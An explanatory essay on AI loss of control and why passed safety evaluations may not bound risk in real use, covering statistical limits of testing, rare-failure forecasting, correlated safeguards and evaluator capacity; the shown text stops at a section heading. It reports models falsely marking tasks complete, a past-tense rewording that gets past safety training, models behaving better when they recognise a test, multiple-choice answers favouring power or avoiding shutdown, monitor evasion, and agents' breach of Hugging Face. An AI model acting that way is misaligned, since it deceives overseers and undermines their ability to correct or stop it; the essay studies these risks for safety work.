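# Loss of control and the gap between AI safety evaluations and danger in real use

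## Loss of control, safety evaluation and the steps to release

In AI safety, loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human control and people cannot reliably correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It has become more pressing because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now build agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with little or no human approval, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code repository.

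Before releasing such a system, a developer usually runs safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the system can do, what it tends to do and what its safeguards prevent. Companies and governments base their release decisions partly on the results. How far they can rely on these results depends on how closely the tests resemble the system's later work and on which failures they fear in that work.

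### Definitions of loss of control

Researchers use "loss of control" for events of very different size. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a system durably operating beyond effective human control and causing irreversible consequences. Bengio and colleagues likewise mean scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Huang and colleagues point out that, under such a demanding definition, nobody can fully observe loss of control until it is too late to prevent it, so researchers have to study precursors.

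Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control more narrowly, for AI agents inside the company that built them. Under their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment processes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. The time limit matters because being able to undo a bad change in an hour is of little use if the damage takes ten minutes. They also examined what developers have published about their own controls and flagged, among other things, a 30-minute monitoring delay, given how fast agents act.

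The narrowest definition comes from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which treats loss of control as something an auditor can read off the records of a single run. Write *s* for the state of the environment at some moment and *a* for the action that the agent executes. Loss of control occurs if, at any moment in the run,

- *a* lies outside the set of actions that the operator authorised in state *s*;
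- *a* changes something that an outsider can observe; and
- no prevention mechanism interrupts the change.

Under this definition, loss of control has not occurred if an agent only considers a forbidden action or attempts one that the system blocks. An advantage of the definition is that it doesn't require guessing what goes on inside the model. It also sets no threshold of harm, so wrongly deleting one file would count, as would disabling a power grid.

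*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus that policymakers could use. It proposes three degrees instead: "deviation" for some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes of the highest severity, such as human extinction. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cite loss of control as a risk, but Carlucci and colleagues judge that neither defines it completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

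The ambiguity has already reached the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said that a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That allegation fits the sense of the term in *The Missing Boundary*, but it is not a claim that OpenAI has permanently lost the ability to stop its systems.

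### Hazards, incidents and catastrophes

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard in their glossary as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues borrow from the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants and define it as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A system can be in such a state before anything has gone wrong. One of their examples is a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its actual capabilities.

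An incident is a case in which a system has failed, or someone has misused it, in a potentially harmful way. A catastrophe is defined by its scale, and companies and laws set different thresholds. The news site Blockport, in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, reports one threshold of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, notes that the company's other main safety document may define catastrophic risk differently.

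A coding agent that holds a password it does not need is a hazard. If the agent uses the password to alter a live database without permission, the company has an incident. This would become a catastrophe only if the change spread to systems on which many people depend and attempts to stop and repair it failed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. An incident is evidence about the early steps. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish permanent disasters from severe ones that allow recovery. Carlucci and colleagues put the historical precedent rate for catastrophic loss of control at zero.

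### What evaluations measure

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when it tries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on tasks they would have to complete to copy themselves onto new computers, such as obtaining computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that models did well on some of these tasks but could not reliably complete others, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks.

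A propensity evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. In a test called "Lazy Checklist", researchers gave a model unrealistic tasks and checked whether it would falsely mark them as complete. Every model is able to mark a task as complete, so the test does not measure capability.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether protective measures work. In one simple version, evaluators reword a request that a model refuses. Researchers found that putting harmful requests into the past tense could get around a model's safety training.

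A developer who runs only some of these tests can misread the results. If a model answers none of a set of questions about making a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it. In the second case, rephrasing the questions could get the model to answer. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies must test for dangerous capabilities before they add safety measures and test afterwards whether the measures work. Their longer position paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), asks companies to report both sets of results so that policymakers can use them to regulate deployment.

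Huang and colleagues tried to combine many small tests into a forecast. They ran 29 tasks on 13 models, grouped the scores under misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and evasion of monitoring (*E*), and multiplied them:

loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Because the three factors are multiplied, a value near zero on any of them pulls the whole score down, which fits the idea that all three have to coincide. The researchers then tested the models on 400 longer cases in contained simulations, counting a failure only when the agent completed the risky objective and an automated monitor missed it. The correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84 across models, and 0.57 across individual models and scenarios. Short tests can therefore predict failures in longer ones. However, the scenarios drew on the same traits that the score measures, which makes a correlation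 more likely, and the failures were simulated, so it is unclear how well the score would predict behavior in real use.

### System cards and safety cases

Developers publish the results of such tests in a system card, a document released with the model that describes how they evaluated it and what safeguards it has. A system card can list many test results without stating what would have to be true for those results to show that the release is safe.

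A safety case has to supply that link. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an aspiration for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

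A pilot assessment at OpenAI gives a sense of what the parts of such an argument look like. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, will examine four claims there, which the newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not draw out such subversion;
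- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If the last claim is false, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence, since some attempts may have gone undetected.

### One model from research to release

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of how the checks change as a model moves closer to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

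During research, the main protection is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Developers also watch for dangerous capabilities as they appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for these capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal committee recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

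This second rule became relevant to Astra while the model was still in development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also reported pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while staff hardened the research environments and extended monitoring. By 1 September, the company had run further evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each step. This finding is about Astra's capabilities and does not establish what the model tends to do.

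In internal deployment, employees use a model for their own work. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's account of this stage. Staff can let a model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), system-level protections and live monitoring for attempts to get around restrictions or send data where it should not go. Carlucci and colleagues regard this stage as especially risky because an agent may be able to change the code, and even the training and evaluation systems, of the company that is supposed to control it.

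Internal use is a further test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. In limited internal use, the model showed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

In external deployment, customers send the model requests that the developer does not choose. OpenAI says it aims at this stage to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. For Astra, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards at release, covering cyber abuse, alignment and monitoring.

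### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They trace the gap to three weaknesses. Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in practice, and nobody can anticipate every way a widely used system might fail.

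Tests can overstate how useful a model is, since one that excels on neat exam questions may be of little help in an office. They can also miss dangers. In one study that the review cites, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. But a test can also make a model look worse than it is if a contrived scenario provokes behavior that ordinary work never would, so a gap between test results and real use does not prove that real use is more dangerous.

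Apollo Research (2024) coined a similar phrase, "the evals gap", for a different problem: the quality and quantity of tests needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace the tests that exist. More and better tests would close that gap, but they would narrow the evaluation gap only to the extent that they resembled real use.

### The argument and the evidence for it

The case for doubting a passed evaluation runs as follows.

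1. Evaluations sample a small number of the conditions under which a system could operate.
2. Live use, meaning real work for real users, differs from those conditions in ways that affect what the system does.
3. Faster release leaves developers and outside testers less time to find the difference.
4. A system can therefore pass its evaluations and still pose a serious danger in use.

The conclusion is that this can happen, not that it is likely. The first two premises are almost enough to establish it. The missing assumption is that some of the untested conditions give the system enough access and permission for a failure to do serious harm. Premise 3 is about how often developers release a system with an undiscovered danger and how long the danger stays undiscovered, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

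Assessing the first premise requires both theory and system cards. The theory needed is particularly the statistics of how much can be learned about rare failures from a series of tests that found none. System cards record what a developer tested.

Two kinds of study examine how a model's behavior differs between tests and real use. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of a test and hold the rest fixed. For instance, they may vary the cues that lead to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This can identify a cause, though in an artificial setting. Comparisons of the same model in tests and in live use give a better measure of the difference but are worse at explaining it.

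The relevant evidence for premise 3 is the record of release dates, testing time and staffing. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. This shows that companies have an incentive to hurry, but not how far they act on it. OpenAI's pause in August is a counterexample, at least for one company over two weeks.

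Case reports can support the conclusion directly by showing that a system passed its tests and then did harm. They cannot show how common this is, but monitoring data can if it also includes uneventful runs. Neither can supply a rate for catastrophic loss of control, which has no precedent, so the argument there has to rely on theory and expert judgement, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

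## What a passed test can show about rare and new hazards

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test tasks and sees no dangerous failure. This rules out a high failure rate, since a model that failed on one task in a hundred would almost certainly have failed at least once. But the model could still fail on one task in 100,000. Elementary probability is enough to work out which failure rates the result rules out, as long as the tests resemble live use in certain ways. Medical researchers and aircraft engineers worked through this problem decades before AI developers faced it.

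### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on any one task. It passes a task with probability 1 − *p*. If the tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one is no help in predicting another, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually discard any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

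(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

With 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, the clean result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures, though the true number may be zero. The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume in the same way, under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, while the broadest also includes gibberish and failures to refuse. One model produced gibberish in 6.10% of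 its answers. Another almost never did but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, so the comparison between the two changed with the definition.

Drug regulators require the same calculation for a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters just as much in AI testing. If an automated grader notices only half of a model's failures, a test with no recorded failures bounds only the rate of failures the grader would notice, and the bound on the rate of all failures doubles to 6/*n*.

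After a failure during testing, a tester can still show that the failure rate is below a given limit, but needs more trials to do so. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by reinforcement learning, gives the number of trials needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. It is 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

### Failures too rare for the sample

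Now take a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a sample of one million contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. A billion conversations in live use would contain about 100 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case in advance, the developer would have to test about 30 million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and live use at billions of queries a day.

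Even large tests can miss rare behaviours. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had unreleased OpenAI models continue real conversations recorded from earlier models. They predicted in advance that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above their detection threshold of about 0.003%. A behaviour just under that threshold could occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

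How many clean tests are enough depends on what is at stake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a number from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *O* be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe, and let *Λ* be the factor by which a clean result reduces those odds. If releasing an unsafe model would cost *L* times as much as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when

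*O* × *Λ* ≤ 1/*L*

A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay needs at least 915 clean tests for a harm rate of 1 in 100. The minimum rises to 9,204 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, the smallest number is well within existing practice and the largest is beyond it.

### The same limit in aircraft software

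Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

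They then asked what a failure-free test could establish. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, who has watched it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore support an even chance of a thousand more, and an even chance of a billion more requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who starts with strong confidence in the software can do better. But in one of the paper's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must essentially believe before testing that the software can run that long without failure.

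Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

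A developer might instead point to a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if *n* earlier products of the same process all met the requirement, and the observer had no prior opinion about the process, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is hard to maintain when each new AI model is supposed to do things that its predecessor couldn't.

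Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. In the test data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the common faults had shown up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to rebuild their confidence in the system afterwards. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failed test has a similar problem, because the earlier clean results came from the old model.

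The comparison with aircraft has limits. AI developers can run many conversations in parallel, faster than users would hold them, and some failures are mild enough that a rate of one in 10,000 is tolerable. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough to reach the aircraft standard for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, but the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test environment and the procedure for judging the results. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that how much testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

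### What the bound assumes

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that test conditions match those of live use, and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for AI agents.

Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and a model either always fails a given task or never does. The developer has then seen only 100 independent results, and the upper bound is 3 in 100. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published zero and near-zero results and found that developers counted trials in different ways. A figure from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks,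 with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini described between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. If a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, readers cannot calculate a bound. The paper examined only one document per developer, so it does not show how common these practices are.

The conditions change whenever a customer gives an agent a new tool or permission. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. For example, a model that can only draft emails cannot send one to the wrong person, so ten thousand drafting runs without a failure are a poor basis for estimating what happens once it can send them.

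Longer sessions are riskier even if the chance of failure at each step stays the same. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a session of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of containing a failure. The risk is even harder to estimate if the chance per step changes during the session, for instance because mistakes accumulate. Butler and Finelli noted that testers would then have to estimate the failure rate separately for each moment of interest. It is not clear how much this matters for language models. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next response in each conversation, and in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. But most of their data was ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and an agent that works alone for hours may be different.

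Testing agents one at a time also misses failures that arise from their interaction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering and points out that every AI in a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it while the whole system still reaches a hazardous state. If one agent deleted files nobody had opened for a day and another stored backups it would not open for a week, each would pass its own test, but the first would delete the second's backups. The paper leaves systems with several AI agents for future work, so it shows how such a hazard can arise but not how often.

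The conditions of an ability test include how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and over a 99% chance in 500. An evaluator who stops at five will probably record no successes, but a determined attacker may keep trying.

The last assumption is new to engineering. Aircraft software does not behave better because it is being tested, but a model that recognises a test might. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten of its 10,000 tests and never fails those, however it would behave in real use. Only the other 1,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, so the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the clean record would put no limit on its failure rate in live use. Experiments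 can test whether current models change their behaviour in this way.

These departures can make live use either safer or more dangerous than the tests. In both cases, 3/*n* no longer applies to live use, and passing the same tests again doesn't change that.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues learn more from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses will almost always look safe if the tester samples one response. Testers can still measure this probability by using the probabilities a language model assigns to possible outputs or by sampling many responses to the same query.

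The riskiest query in a large collection will usually be riskier than the riskiest in a small one. Jones and colleagues use four steps to forecast how much riskier it will be.

1. They estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test set and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
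3. They extend the line to the point where that share is 1 in *n*, with *n* the number of queries expected in live use.
4. They convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is their forecast for the riskiest of the *n* queries.

The justification for the straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the relation is approximately straight at the top end.

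They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the settings they tried for the riskiest query, they came that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been large. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high over many queries even when no single query was likely to produce one.

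A second experiment tested behaviour closer to loss of control. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which would gain the model power, keep it from going offline or move its important data outside. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts.

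This forecasting method improves on counting failures, but only for rare hazards. The test queries and the simulated live queries came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking for different things. The largest forecast covered about a thousand times more queries than the test, far short of the increase from a few thousand test queries to billions in real use.

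Later work has reduced the number of samples this measurement needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often. The researchers sample from the unsafe version, then weight each output to correct for how much less likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful output. The method estimates the risk of a given query, so a developer still has to know which queries will arrive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for models whose internals the tester can't see.

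### Oversampling dangerous situations

Testers can apply the same kind of correction to situations. They fill the test with dangerous ones, then multiply the failure rate in each by how often that situation occurs in live use.

Suppose an agent comes across an unprotected administrator password in 1 out of 100,000 live tasks. A tester plants one in each of 10,000 test tasks, and the agent never misuses it. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the agent misuses fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the passwords it finds. Multiplying by 1 in 100,000 gives a bound of 3 in a billion for live tasks. Without planting passwords, the tester would have needed a billion tasks with no misuse to reach the same bound.

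This largely answers the objection that rare failures take too much testing to find, but only for situations that somebody thought of, because a situation missing from the test has no result to multiply. The correction also requires knowing how common the situation is. If customers connect the agent to their own servers and it finds passwords a hundred times more often, the bound becomes a hundred times looser. The planted passwords must also resemble real ones closely enough that the agent treats them the same way.

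Jones and colleagues argue that testers who deliberately search for failures can find behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss other behaviour by looking in the wrong place. Williams and colleagues, whose own method relies on representative conversations, still consider purpose-built tests crucial for unlikely and severe cases. A developer needs both purpose-built tests and representative samples, since the samples can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

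### Arguing that the model is unable to do harm

A developer can avoid estimating rates by showing that a model cannot complete a step the harm requires. For example, agents struggled with cloud providers' identity checks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. An agent that cannot pass these checks cannot rent servers to copy itself onto, however many conversations it has and whatever it tends to do. Whether the model recognizes the test also matters less when the test measures ability, unless the model deliberately does badly.

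Evidence that a model cannot do something consists of failed attempts, so its strength depends on how well the testers tried to elicit the ability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a fixed number of attempts. The paper warns against treating these bounds as unconditional safety claims, because they hold only under assumptions about how the task works and how the results carry over to other settings. Audits do not test those assumptions, and when they change, the number of attempts a bound covers can change substantially.

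The argument can also stop holding quickly as models improve. If a harmful task has five steps that must all succeed, an agent that succeeds at each step half the time completes the task in about 3% of attempts. At 80% per step, it completes the task about a third of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the agent gets no second tries, which would help it. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore make a task that seemed beyond the agent practical within a few model generations. A customer can also supply the missing step, for instance by passing the identity check and handing the account to the agent.

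A developer can't argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of a task once the model can do the whole task. OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so it can no longer make this argument about Astra in that area. It has to argue that the model will not carry out cyberattacks without authorisation, or that safeguards will stop them, and evidence for either claim is again subject to the problem of sampling. The argument from inability may still hold for other harms, where Astra cannot yet do some necessary step.

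### Relying on several safeguards at once

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a developer can use several. Suppose that a model's safety training, an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. If they miss cases independently, all three will miss the same case only once in a million. Supporting the 1-in-100 rates would take roughly 300 tests of each safeguard without a miss, which a developer could easily run.

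The estimated reliability of a system with backups depends heavily on whether its parts are assumed to fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, examined this in software where separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the system executes once a second, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million, assuming the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

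John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 of them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that would apply even to teams that never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

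Shared weaknesses can make two safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose each safeguard misses 1 case in 100 overall, but all the misses fall among the hardest 2% of cases, where each misses half, independently of the other. Both will then miss the same case about once in 200 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their misses were independent across all cases. AI safeguards can also fail together for other reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent it checks may well miss the same problems. An attacker can also keep searching for a request that gets past every safeguard.

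Extra safeguards are still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite clear evidence that using diverse versions makes software somewhat more reliable than using a single version. But a developer cannot multiply the individual failure rates and report the product as the risk. An absence of joint failures in testing doesn't justify the multiplication either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

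A more efficient test also uses oversampling. Testers can collect cases that the monitor has missed and give only those to the human reviewer. If the monitor misses 1 case in 100 and the reviewer catches all of 300 such misses, the testers can bound the rate of joint failure at about 1 in 10,000 without assuming that the two fail independently. The bound covers only the kinds of cases that the testers managed to collect.

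## Why oversight may thin as releases come faster

Collecting 300 cases that a monitor has missed and testing a human reviewer on them could easily take weeks. If the developer changes the model or the monitor, somebody has to do the work again. Faster releases therefore create more testing work and leave less time for it. They can also weaken oversight even at a company with plenty of evaluators, because people learn to trust a system that has not yet done any harm.

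### More releases for the same evaluators

Suppose a developer has 20 evaluators who work five days a week, and a full assessment of a new model takes 900 person-days. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) If the company releases a model every 26 weeks, the time available for each release is

20 × 5 × 26 = 2,600 person-days

The evaluators can finish the assessment and still have 1,700 person-days to follow up odd results and build new tests. If the company releases a model every seven weeks, they have only

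20 × 5 × 7 = 700 person-days

which is 78% of what the assessment requires. The company would need 26 evaluators to assess every release in full, and they would have almost no time for anything else.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluators cut. If they run every test 22% fewer times, 10,000 clean trials become about 7,800, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 3 to 3.9 in 10,000. It would be worse to keep all the old tests, which are ready to run, and stop building new ones for hazards they don't cover.

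The developer could hire more people or automate some of the work, but staff are not the only constraint. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage limit. Tests also become more expensive to build as models master the existing ones. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws, and EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. So the 900 person-days in the example would probably grow over time.

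### Small updates and reused evidence

A developer can save evaluators' time by reserving full assessments for big changes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, had increased fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary, although a designated officer could still order it.

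Anthropic's rule compared each update with the last fully assessed model, so a series of small updates could still trigger a new assessment. Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5. The third update would have 3.4 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, and the fourth would have 5.1 times, enough to trigger a new assessment. If staff compared each update only with the one before, the ratio would always be 1.5, and after ten updates the model would have almost 58 times the original effective compute without ever triggering a full test.

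With a release every seven weeks, the six-month criterion would require a full assessment for at least every fourth release. The 20 evaluators would then have 2,800 person-days for each assessment, which is more than enough, but up to three releases in a row could rely on the assessment of an older model. Neither criterion covered changes in what a model was allowed to do, so connecting the same model to a customer's payment system would not have triggered a full assessment by itself.

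Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all the company's publicly released models. In its recommendations for the whole industry, the company notes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs its own. This is reasonable if the models are alike in the ways that affect risk, but a developer needs some evidence about a new model to know whether it is similar enough.

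Another way to reuse evidence is to compare a new model with an old one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already judged safe enough to release. If that earlier judgement was right, consistently lower scores are good evidence that the new model is no more dangerous in that area, but any mistake in the judgement carries over to the assessment of the new model.

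A looser standard that lets each new model score slightly higher than the last allows risk to build up. If each model may exceed the last by two points, the tenth successor could be 20 points above the only model that anyone examined thoroughly. The tests may also become less informative. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that evidence that gave confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because newer models can recognise test environments that seemed realistic to their predecessors.

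### Reviewers who see mostly harmless requests

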